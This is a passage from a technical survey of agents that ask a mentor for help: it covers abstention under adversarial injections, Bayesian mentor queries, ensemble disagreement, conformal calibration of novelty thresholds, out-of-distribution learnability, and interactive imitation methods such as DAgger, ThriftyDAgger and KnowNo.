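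In practice, most inputs are ordinary and some are strange. Two papers from 2026 study a model of this situation that Goel and colleagues introduced in 2023. A stream of T inputs contains ordinary inputs, drawn independently from one distribution, and any number of injected inputs chosen by an adversary. The learner can't tell them apart. It predicts one of two labels for each input or abstains. Every wrong prediction counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

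Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, first suppose that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. For a class with VC dimension d, their algorithm makes at most

d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

mistakes, and the expected number of needless abstentions over the entire run is at most two. For d = 10 and a million inputs, the limit is 480 mistakes. The number of coordinates in an input doesn't appear in the bound.

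Their learner measures how much ambiguity remains. Let ρⱼ be the chance that the remaining rules can label j new ordinary inputs in every possible way, so that ρ₁ is the chance that an ordinary input falls in the disagreement region. The total ambiguity is

ρ₀ + T · ρ₁ + T² · ρ₂ + … + Tᵈ · ρ_d

where ρ₀ is 1 as long as any rule remains. For each new input, the learner works out what this total would become under either label. If both results exceed three quarters of the current total, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more ambiguity, so a mistake cuts the total by at least a quarter. The total starts no higher than (1 + T)ᵈ and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes. An ordinary input triggers an abstention with a probability of at most 2/T.

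Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner often predicts inside the disagreement region. In the problem with one exceptional string, it never abstains. It predicts "no" until its one mistake, because the label "yes" would leave a single rule and hardly any ambiguity.

If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the task is much harder. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first algorithm that works for every class with finite VC dimension, provided that the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance. It makes on the order of T^(3a) mistakes and d² · T^(1−a) needless abstentions, apart from logarithmic factors, where the designer can choose a between 0 and 1/3. Blanchard and colleagues improved this to

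T^a mistakes and d · T^(1−a) needless abstentions

for any a from 0 up to 1. With the best balance, the two add up to the order of √(dT), or about 3,200 for d = 10 and a million inputs if we ignore constants.

They also prove that for each d, there are classes for which no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof for d = 1 resembles the problem with one exceptional string, repeated many times. Suppose the stream consists of B blocks, each with s possible inputs, one of which is an exception. Only one block contains ordinary inputs, but the learner can't tell which. If it always predicts "no", it makes up to one mistake per block, or about B in total. If it abstains on every new input, it abstains up to s times per block, but only the abstentions in the ordinary block count, so the total is at most s. Setting B = T^a and s = T^(1−a) gives the two sides of the trade-off.

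Linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of n numbers with a cutoff, have VC dimension n + 1. Against injections fixed in advance, the number of needless abstentions therefore grows only in proportion to n. If the adversary can react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues' bounds become

T^a + n⁵ · log⁵T mistakes and n⁵ · T^(1−a) · log⁵T needless abstentions

up to constants. Yu and Blanchard's bound on needless abstentions grew slightly more slowly with n, as n^4.67, but allowed T^(3a) mistakes. Doubling n multiplies n⁵ by 32, whereas it squares the number of cells needed to cover a space. The polynomial bounds are still large. For n = 10, the limit on mistakes exceeds the number of inputs until the run reaches about two trillion steps.

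### Why a mentor would still be busy

The model doesn't count abstentions on injected inputs, but a mentor would still have to answer the questions they generate. Suppose the example with blocks has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 inputs each. A learner that abstains on every new input makes at most 1,000 needless abstentions, but a mentor could have to answer several hundred thousand questions. The bounds therefore limit how often the learner asks about ordinary inputs, but not how often it asks overall.

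The model also permits mistakes and counts them all equally. If errors are irreparable, even one of the 480 may be too many. The theorems on agents with mentors use distance to limit the harm from each mistake, which is why their bounds contain the exponent n.

Blanchard and colleagues' learner also gets more feedback than an agent with a mentor. It sees the correct label after each prediction, whereas the agent gets no answer when it acts alone.

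Finally, the correct rule must belong to the class the learner considers. Zhang and Chaudhuri study the case where the labels differ from the best rule in that class on up to l inputs. For some classes, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must then make at least l mistakes. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* calls the need for a perfect model a major limitation of KWIK and studies a version that tolerates approximation errors.

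A designer could choose a much larger class to make sure it contains the correct rule, but this worsens the bounds. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) assume little more than that good predictions and good decisions to abstain change gradually with the input. In their model, each abstention adds to the learner's loss and hides the correct label. The main term in their regret bound has the same exponent as Liaw and Plaut's, (n+1)/(n+2), because their algorithm also has to cover the input space.

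### Bayesian agents with a mentor

An agent can also give each hypothesis a probability, update the probabilities as it learns, and pay attention only to the more plausible ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply this to an agent that imitates its mentor. At each step, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the most probable models of the mentor.
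2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. It uses the remaining probability to query the mentor.

Suppose one model of a doctor gives follow-up a 90% chance and discharge a 10% chance, while another gives them 60% and 40%. The agent orders follow-up with probability 60%, discharges the patient with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If the two models agreed exactly, the agent would never ask, even if the doctor's choice was close to random.

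Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent asks its mentor approaches zero, and that events unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge. Neither the world nor the mentor has to follow a simple pattern, as long as the mentor's policy is among the agent's hypotheses. In a toy example, an agent recommended restaurants to a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The agent started with 531,441 possible models of the mentor. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, it asked the mentor an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

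The method can still require exponentially many questions when there is one exceptional string. Suppose the agent starts by considering all 2ⁿ rules equally likely and treats them all as plausible models. For each new string, one model assigns probability 1 to "yes" and the others assign probability 1 to "no". The lowest probability of each answer across these models is therefore zero, so the agent always asks. Its query probability eventually reaches zero, but this may take 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

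*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that also pursues rewards. The agent considers the most probable models of the world until their total probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. It defers to the mentor when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, or when a randomly drawn pair of hypotheses, one about the world and one about the mentor, suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better.

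This agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. For any event that has never happened, its hypotheses include a copy of the true world in which all rewards stop once the event occurs. No observation can count against this copy before the event does occur. If β is high enough, the agent keeps taking the copy seriously, so it either avoids causing the event or asks. The chance that it ever causes the event for the first time without the mentor is at most

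(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent initially gives the copy. If w is one in a billion, keeping this chance below 1% requires the agent to ignore no more than one part in 100 billion of its belief. The events must also be simple enough for the agent's models to recognise.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the query probability approaches zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, but they don't prove how long either takes. The hypotheses can include every computable model of the world, which makes it fairly safe to assume that the true model is among them, but updating their probabilities is then intractable.

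*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains definite limits by assuming finitely many hypotheses, situations and actions. Each of the N hypotheses describes both the world and the mentor, who never takes an action that ruins the long-term outcome. The agent asks whenever it proposes an action that the mentor would never take under at least one hypothesis the agent still holds. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

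If the agent effectively plans h steps ahead, the bound on its total regret relative to the best possible policy grows as h^(3/4), and the bound on its number of queries grows as h^(1/4), ignoring other factors. For a million steps, h^(1/4) is only about 32. But both bounds also contain the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. Twenty independent yes/no uncertainties about the world make N about a million and N^(3/2) about a billion. The agent also has to check its proposal against every remaining hypothesis at each step.

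### Ensembles as a practical substitute

Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a large set of scans, so designers train a few, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The networks usually have the same design but start from different random values and process the training data in different orders. The detector that caught all 13 failures of Bennett and colleagues' liver program was an ensemble of five.

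*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) tests such methods on networks that replace engineering simulations. It notes that an ensemble doesn't explicitly compare new inputs with the training inputs. An ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs only if its members happen to respond to them differently. A version space contains every rule that fits the training data, including the odd ones, while an ensemble contains only a few rules that the same training method prefers. Five networks trained only on strings labelled "no" would probably all answer "no" for the exceptional string, so the agent wouldn't ask.

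Suppose each of five networks in an ensemble is wrong on 10% of unfamiliar inputs. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only one input in 100,000. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) measures shared errors by the correlation between two members' errors. In a simple model, all members give the same answer on some fraction of inputs and err independently on the rest, and the correlation equals that fraction. With a correlation of 0.37, all five would be wrong on about 3.7% of unfamiliar inputs, which is thousands of times as many as if their errors were independent.

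Correlations of this size are common. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Two judges that differed only in the random choices made during training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models doesn't always solve the problem, though. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The error correlation averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, so the 17 models provided about as much evidence as three independent ones.

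Agreement among hypotheses can be least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where the agent most needs it. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026), three classifiers diagnosed bearing faults under operating conditions left out of their training. All three agreed on 28% of the inputs, and 29% of those answers were wrong. An agent that asked for help whenever the classifiers disagreed would have asked on about 72% of inputs and still answered wrongly, without asking, on about 8% of all inputs.

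*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so an agent that acted only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6%. But it would also have asked whenever a single weak model was wrong. When disagreement determines whether the agent asks, adding a model that makes different mistakes can be more useful than adding one that makes fewer mistakes.

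Ensembles of nearly identical networks can still detect changes that a single network does not. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three copies of a program that outlines brain tumours, each trained with different random choices. When the researchers corrupted the scans, disagreement among the copies rose while a single copy's confidence did not. The disagreement was still small, and only its rise relative to ordinary scans was informative. A hospital using this method would still have to decide how much disagreement should trigger a request for human review.

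## Setting the threshold for asking

An agent can use a distance, a likelihood or the disagreement within an ensemble as its novelty score, but somebody has to choose the score above which it asks. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using familiar examples. It keeps the rate of false alarms below a chosen limit in any number of dimensions, but it gives no such guarantee for missed novelties.

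### Calibrating on familiar examples

1. Choose a, the largest acceptable chance of asking about a familiar input.
2. Set aside m familiar examples that played no part in building the detector, and compute their novelty scores.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score at position (m + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Ask about any new input that scores higher.

With 999 scans and a limit of 1%, the position is 1,000 × 0.99, so the threshold is the 990th score. Another familiar scan would bring the total to 1,000 scores. If the scans were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 1%, or possibly lower if some scores are tied.

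Only the ranks matter, so the limit holds whether a scan consists of one number or a million, and even if the novelty score is useless. The condition that every order is equally likely is called exchangeability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it, but scans taken before and after a change of scanner may not. The method needs at least 99 examples for a limit of 1%. With fewer, the threshold's position lies beyond the end of the list, so there is no finite threshold and the agent never asks.

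The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that a user has only one set, which may happen to give a higher rate. With 999 calibration scans, about 7% of hospitals would have a true rate above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter versions that hold for a chosen share of users. Setting a single threshold at the 995th score instead of the 990th would give each hospital about a 97% chance that its true rate is at most 1%, but it would also let more unfamiliar scans through.

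### No matching limit on missed novelty

If new inputs produce the same range of scores as familiar ones, an agent calibrated to 1% asks about only 1% of them. If they produce lower scores, as house numbers did in models trained on photographs, it asks about even fewer.

For nearly any score, some new distribution of inputs gets the same scores as the familiar one. Zhang and colleagues prove this by moving probability between inputs that share a score. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly in all directions around an average, and the score is the distance from that average. New inputs that all lie in one direction, but have the same distribution of distances, get the same scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to several new distributions that get the same scores as the familiar one and as each other. In this example, each new input could also have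 come from the familiar source, so acting on it may be harmless. But a truly strange input also gets an ordinary score when a network gives it the features of an ordinary input.

### When detection can be learned

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, bears on whether a better learning method could avoid this problem. It studies algorithms that train only on familiar examples. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the number of examples grows, for every permitted pair of familiar and new distributions.

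If familiar and new inputs can come from any pair of distributions, detection isn't learnable, because the two distributions can overlap. Suppose 8 mm nodules occur in both. Asking about them is right only if new inputs are common. The algorithm is trained without new inputs, so it can't estimate how common they are, and no single rule is best both when they are rare and when they are common.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the class of rules has finite VC dimension, each input is flagged by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept as familiar. Without overlap, detection is learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the class contains practically every rule. Digital X-rays have finitely many possible pixel patterns, but if any unseen pattern might need flagging, the agent can safely accept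 only exact repeats.

Detection can also be learned when the inputs are bounded and finitely many familiar distributions are possible, but only if, for each familiar distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest achievable error on both the familiar inputs and every permitted kind of new input.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap does not guarantee learnability. They disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper with a class of VC dimension 1, in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. As with the single exceptional string, familiar examples don't reveal which number is the exception. If a share s of inputs is new, no learner can guarantee an error below s(1 − s). For s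 = 10% that is 9%, compared with 10% for an agent that never asks.

An agent can learn to detect new inputs if they are always farther than some known distance from familiar ones. It can then accept everything within that distance of a familiar example and never miss a new input. But it needs enough examples to keep false alarms low, and that number grows rapidly with dimension. Suppose familiar inputs lie in a cube of side 1, and the known distance is just large enough to span a cell of side 0.1. By the earlier limit on unvisited cells, 3,700 examples are enough to bring false alarms down to 1% in two dimensions, while 370 billion are enough in ten. These examples don't need a mentor's answers, but somebody has to know that they are familiar.

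Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results for densities that vary smoothly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have properties like this.

### An average is not a promise to each patient

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Conformal methods can make such ranges correct for 95% of patients overall. But the ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

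Ideally, the 95% guarantee would hold for each patient, given that patient's exact measurements. Barber and colleagues restate a known proof that, without further assumptions, such a guarantee forces the ranges to be infinitely wide on average for almost every patient whose exact measurements have zero probability of recurring. With continuous measurements, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that the drug works differently for those exact measurements. A smoothness assumption, such as local generalization, could rule this out.

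Requiring 95% coverage only within each group that makes up at least a tenth of patients barely helps. Barber and colleagues show that a method with this guarantee can do essentially no better than one that gives everybody 99.5% ranges. The ranges can be narrower if the designer names a limited collection of groups in advance.

False alarms can be just as uneven. An overall rate of 1% could mean 20% for a group that makes up a twentieth of patients and zero for everyone else. A hospital could calibrate each group separately, but each would need at least 99 examples. Twenty yes/no properties define about a million groups, which would need about 104 million examples in total.

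### Nine justified questions out of 109

Suppose an agent receives 10,000 inputs a day and 1 in 1,000 is new. Its detector catches 90% of new inputs and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. Each day, it catches 9 of the 10 new inputs and flags about 100 of the 9,990 familiar ones. The mentor therefore gets about 109 questions a day, of which 9, or about 8%, concern something new. Most questions are unnecessary, even with these low error rates, because familiar inputs far outnumber new ones. Whether people stay attentive when most questions are unnecessary is a separate problem.

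A designer can instead limit the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, defines as the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs. Bates and colleagues start by giving each input a p-value. With high scores meaning novelty, it is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

They prove that the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works with these p-values. To keep the false discovery rate at 10% among N inputs, it finds the largest number i such that i inputs have p-values of at most 0.1 · i/N, and flags those i inputs. Flagging ten inputs out of 10,000 requires p-values of at most 0.0001. That takes at least 9,999 calibration examples, and with exactly that many, each of the ten inputs must score higher than all of them. The procedure also needs the whole day's inputs before it flags any, but an agent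 usually has to act on each one as it arrives.

Another approach is to assign a penalty to each question. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces this to Chow's work. If the penalty for a mistake is 50 times the penalty for a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 2%. Unlike a false alarm limit, this accounts for stakes, but it requires accurate error probabilities, which are hardest to get for unfamiliar inputs. Mao also describes methods that train a separate rejector, because a threshold on the predictor's own confidence is generally not the best rule.

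### A robot that asks when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal calibration to a robot's choice of action. Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model propose four next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo keeps those above a cutoff. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

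To set the cutoff, Ren and colleagues collected 400 situations and labelled the right option in each, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours. They scored each situation as 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option. They then sorted the scores and chose as the cutoff the one at the position needed to keep the right option in a given share of new situations, such as 85%.

KnowNo's calibration controls a different error from calibration on novelty scores. It limits how often KnowNo discards the right option, which is possible because every calibration example includes the right answer. It doesn't limit how often the robot asks. The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples and that the person answers correctly.

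The table shows results from two experiments with real robots. The simpler method keeps the most probable options until their probabilities add up to a set total. Ren and colleagues tuned it to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
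| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

KnowNo reached its planning targets with fewer questions than the simpler method, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting task's trials. Kitchen robots completed fewer tasks than the target because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry it out.

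These figures come from a 2023 language model, and a current one would probably need less help. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, a weaker model that tended to favour options D and E whatever they contained. Calibration kept planning success in the kitchen tasks at 87%, but the system asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gives to a correct option at any step. *CoFineLLM* (2025) similarly scores a planner by its worst error across all steps.

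### Thresholds that go out of date

Calibration becomes less reliable the more later inputs differ from the calibration examples. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to detect failures in two-armed robots. According to the paper, hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot can break the threshold's guarantee.

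In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured false alarm rates in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated on training data for a 10% rate had an actual rate of 19.4%, because later familiar inputs had a different spread.

An agent that learns from its own unchecked decisions can get worse at telling new inputs from familiar ones. Balachandran tested a detector that stores the inputs it rates as most novel and uses them to recognise other new inputs. When a batch contained only familiar inputs, the detector stored the oddest of them as new, which made similar familiar inputs look new as well. When new inputs were rare and came in bursts, over 90% of the stored inputs ended up being familiar ones.

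Without a mentor's answers, the agent can't always tell harmless drift from real novelty. Suppose 5% of inputs are new and look exactly like the highest-scoring 10% of familiar ones. Together, these two groups make up 14.5% of all inputs. Harmless drift could produce the same stream, and in that case a 10% limit on false alarms would let the agent flag only 10% of inputs. It therefore catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the new inputs. If the limit were 1% and the new inputs looked like the highest-scoring 1% of familiar ones, it would catch at most 17%. Balachandran's method, which recalibrates on unlabelled inputs, reduced false alarms to 4.2% on average in the cases affected by drift. It caught about two thirds as many new inputs as an ideal threshold would.

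Standard repairs give some calibration examples more weight than others. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two versions. One gives more weight to recent examples. The other weights each example by how much more common such inputs have become, which requires estimating a ratio of two densities. This ratio is difficult to estimate in high dimension, and no weighting helps with inputs unlike any of the calibration examples.

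A mentor's answers allow the agent to correct its threshold as it works. In the method of Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, a robot predicts the mentor's action along with a margin of error q. Whenever it sees the mentor's actual action, it updates the margin to

q + (γ/p)(e − a)

Here e is 1 if the action fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise, a is the target error rate, γ scales the update, and p is the chance of seeing an answer at that step. If a is 10%, an action outside the margin widens it nine times as much as an action inside narrows it, so the two balance when one action in ten falls outside. The robot asks for help when the margin gets too wide. Zhao and colleagues prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs.

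In a simulation, the mentor suddenly started moving a cup to a different place. With the new method, the share of steps with mentor feedback rose at once from about 20% to 60%, while with an ensemble method it stayed near 30%. But when the robot's starting position changed, the new method had no clear advantage over the ensemble, probably because the margin depends on recent errors and not on how unusual the current input is. The guarantee also concerns a long-run average, so all the errors could fall on unfamiliar inputs.

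Two papers study such guarantees when an opponent controls the inputs. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of queries, the best strategy is then to ask at random, at a constant rate. Asking more often about inputs that seem difficult can't improve the guarantee, because the opponent can exploit any pattern in the queries. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) shows that an agent that gets only partial feedback can still reach its target error rate in the long run.

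Efficiency is harder to guarantee than a target error rate. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) cites proofs that when inputs can shift arbitrarily, no method can be sure of approaching the best possible efficiency, even if it sees every correct answer. The paper's method therefore guarantees the error rate under any change in conditions, but guarantees efficiency only when the inputs come from a fixed distribution.

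## Agents whose own actions lead to new inputs

A calibrated threshold limits false alarms only while new inputs resemble the calibration examples. An agent that acts over many steps can break this condition, because each action affects what it sees next. For example, if a self-driving car drifts half a metre towards the verge, its cameras show a view that the human drivers it learned from may never have recorded. By contrast, when a program misreads one patient's scan, the error does not make the next patient's scan any more unusual.

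### How small errors grow

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy a mentor's recorded behaviour. Suppose such an agent errs on 1% of steps in situations the mentor would also have reached. If it returns to such situations after every error, it averages one error in a task of 100 steps. If its first error instead takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that all its later actions are wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error, it averages about 37 errors in 100 steps and about 114 in 200.

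When an agent picks from a fixed set of actions, such as words or chess moves, the harm from compounding errors grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that it can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Suppose a controller adds an error of 0.001 mm at every step. If the deviation shrinks by a tenth per step, the total never exceeds 0.01 mm. If it grows by a tenth per step, it reaches 14 cm after 100 steps and 1.9 km after 200.

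The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Both settle down if left alone. Each has a mentor whose actions keep it stable but would make the other system unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't reproduce the mentor's actions. Any smooth policy that does reproduce them makes one of the systems unstable, so tiny errors grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a hard case, the learned policies had larger errors than a controller that did nothing.

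The core of this proof needs only two state variables, so imitation can fail on long tasks even when the dimension is low. Dimension matters more for one remedy, which is to spread out the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if they are spread out enough, but a rough count suggests that this could take far more demonstrations in high dimensions. Suppose every state within a distance 2r of the mentor's path needs a demonstration within r. In n dimensions, covering these states takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ times as many balls of radius r as covering a straight path alone, which is more than 500,000 times as many for n = 20.

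### Asking in the states the agent reaches

An agent that can ask doesn't have to cover everything around the mentor's path, only the states that its own errors lead to. DAgger, a method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects answers in those states:

1. Train the agent on the mentor's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the mentor what they would have done in each of these states.
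4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the agent, and return to step 2.

The agent learns to recover from its own errors this way. But in this basic form, it asks about every step, so 100 attempts at a 100-step task produce 10,000 questions.

EnsembleDAgger (2019) requests help more selectively. It trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the demonstrations and uses their disagreement about the next action as a novelty score. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that novelty is not enough, because a robot can fail in a familiar situation that requires precision, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf. They add a risk score, which is 1 minus a learned estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The robot hands over control when either score exceeds its threshold.

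Users of ThriftyDAgger choose a budget, such as asking for human help on 1% of steps. ThriftyDAgger then sets each threshold so that 1% of the scores from previously visited states exceed it. The robot takes back control once its proposed action is close to the human's and its risk score is below the median.

Hoque and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All methods started with 30 demonstrations. Of the methods in the table, SafeDAgger hands control to the human when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the human's, and LazyDAgger does the same but keeps the human in control for longer. With HG-DAgger, a person watches constantly and decides when to step in. The table's counts are averages over successful attempts during training.

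| Method | Handovers per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | none | none | 24% | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24% | 85% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 1.0 | 8 | 49% | 90% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 0.8 | 35 | 49% | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73% | 100% |

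The two scores worked better together than either did alone. Handovers were few, but each lasted many steps, so counting them understates how much the human did. The human took 44 of about 104 actions per attempt (42%) during training, and 20% with the finished policy.

In a second experiment, a surgical robot had to route a cable around four pegs, guided only by camera images of 12,288 numbers each. The robot never succeeded when trained on demonstrations alone. After training with ThriftyDAgger, it succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts by itself and in all 15 with help, with an average of 0.4 handovers per attempt. The novelty score measured how much the copies disagreed about a movement described by two numbers, rather than comparing images. This avoids distances in 12,288 dimensions but fails if all the copies output the same wrong movement.

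### One false alarm in a hundred steps

A false alarm rate that sounds low for one input becomes high over a long task. If the rate is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one needless question in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 1% per task, the rate per step has to fall to 0.01%. That requires a higher threshold, which lets more unfamiliar inputs through. The last column of the table assumes that the scores of familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that the scores of unfamiliar inputs have the same spread but average 3 higher.

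| Steps in the task | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per step | Rate per step that keeps it at 1% per task | Unfamiliar inputs missed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.001% | 90% |

ThriftyDAgger shows the same accumulation. Novelty triggered a handover on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, both close to the 1% target. An attempt took around 100 steps, so even the finished policy handed over control 1.35 times per attempt, though some of those handovers were surely justified.

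Steps in a real task are not independent, because one moment looks much like the next. In the extreme case, one task in 100 triggers an alarm at every step and the other 99 trigger none. Only 1% of tasks then include a needless question, but the total number of alarms is the same as if the steps were independent and each had a 1% chance of triggering one.

An unfamiliar situation that lasts can also help the agent by giving it several chances to notice. If each step were an independent chance, an agent that misses 76% of unfamiliar inputs would raise its first alarm at the fourth step on average, while one that misses 25% would usually raise it at the first. But if the agent's features omit whatever is new, every step gets the same low score and the agent never raises an alarm.

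In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) avoid the accumulation by testing whole runs instead of single steps. Their agent learns from a mentor's demonstrations in one environment and has to work in another, where it has recordings of the mentor without the mentor's actions, such as dashcam footage from a new city. The agent should rarely stop in the first environment, and in the second it should do about as well as the mentor until it stops. Testing every step separately needs a number of recordings that grows with the square of the task's length, a factor of 10,000 for 100 steps.

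Goel and colleagues' algorithm first finds a policy that matches every demonstration. It then selects a small group of other matching policies, called validators, and stops the agent as soon as any validator disagrees with the first policy. If the mentor's policy and 99 validators were drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the 100 would be equally likely to disagree first, so the mentor's policy would be the sole first to disagree in at most 1% of runs. Goel and colleagues extend this argument to find a way of choosing validators that works for every policy the mentor might have. The length of the run doesn't matter, because only the order of the first disagreements counts.

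If the total loss over a task has a fixed limit, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the task's length. For a finite class of deterministic policies, that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies and doesn't depend explicitly on the input dimension. But someone must record the mentor in the new environment beforehand, so the method can't protect an agent in an environment nobody foresaw.

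### When asking beats more demonstrations

Collecting the mentor's answers during the task isn't always better than collecting more demonstrations. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that the apparent advantage disappears when the agent can represent the mentor's policy accurately. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, that proof requires a kind of accuracy that agents can't reach with continuous actions. Asking also helps when the agent is too simple to copy the mentor exactly, which is the case Viano and colleagues study.

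Suppose a mentor walks around some obstacles on the left and others on the right, out of habit. An imitator has to learn the whole pattern of habits, although both ways are equally good. The mentor's value function, which gives the total reward to expect if the mentor takes over after a given action, can be much simpler. Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI, only requires that the agent can represent this function. It asks the mentor about states along the agent's own path and learns a policy for the first step, then for the second, and so on. For a task of H steps, the number of queries is at most of the order of

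H⁵ · R⁴ · log A · log(Q/δ) / ε⁴

where R is the largest possible total reward, A the number of actions, Q the number of candidate value functions, ε the permitted loss and δ the permitted chance of failure. The number of possible states doesn't appear. Without asking, and with no further assumptions, any method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the mentor's policies, and the number of states can be exponential in the dimension.

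With 100 steps, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10¹⁴ queries before logarithmic factors, which is far from practical. In experiments with ten rounds of questions, OVI did better than DAgger, especially when the agent's network was much smaller than the mentor's.

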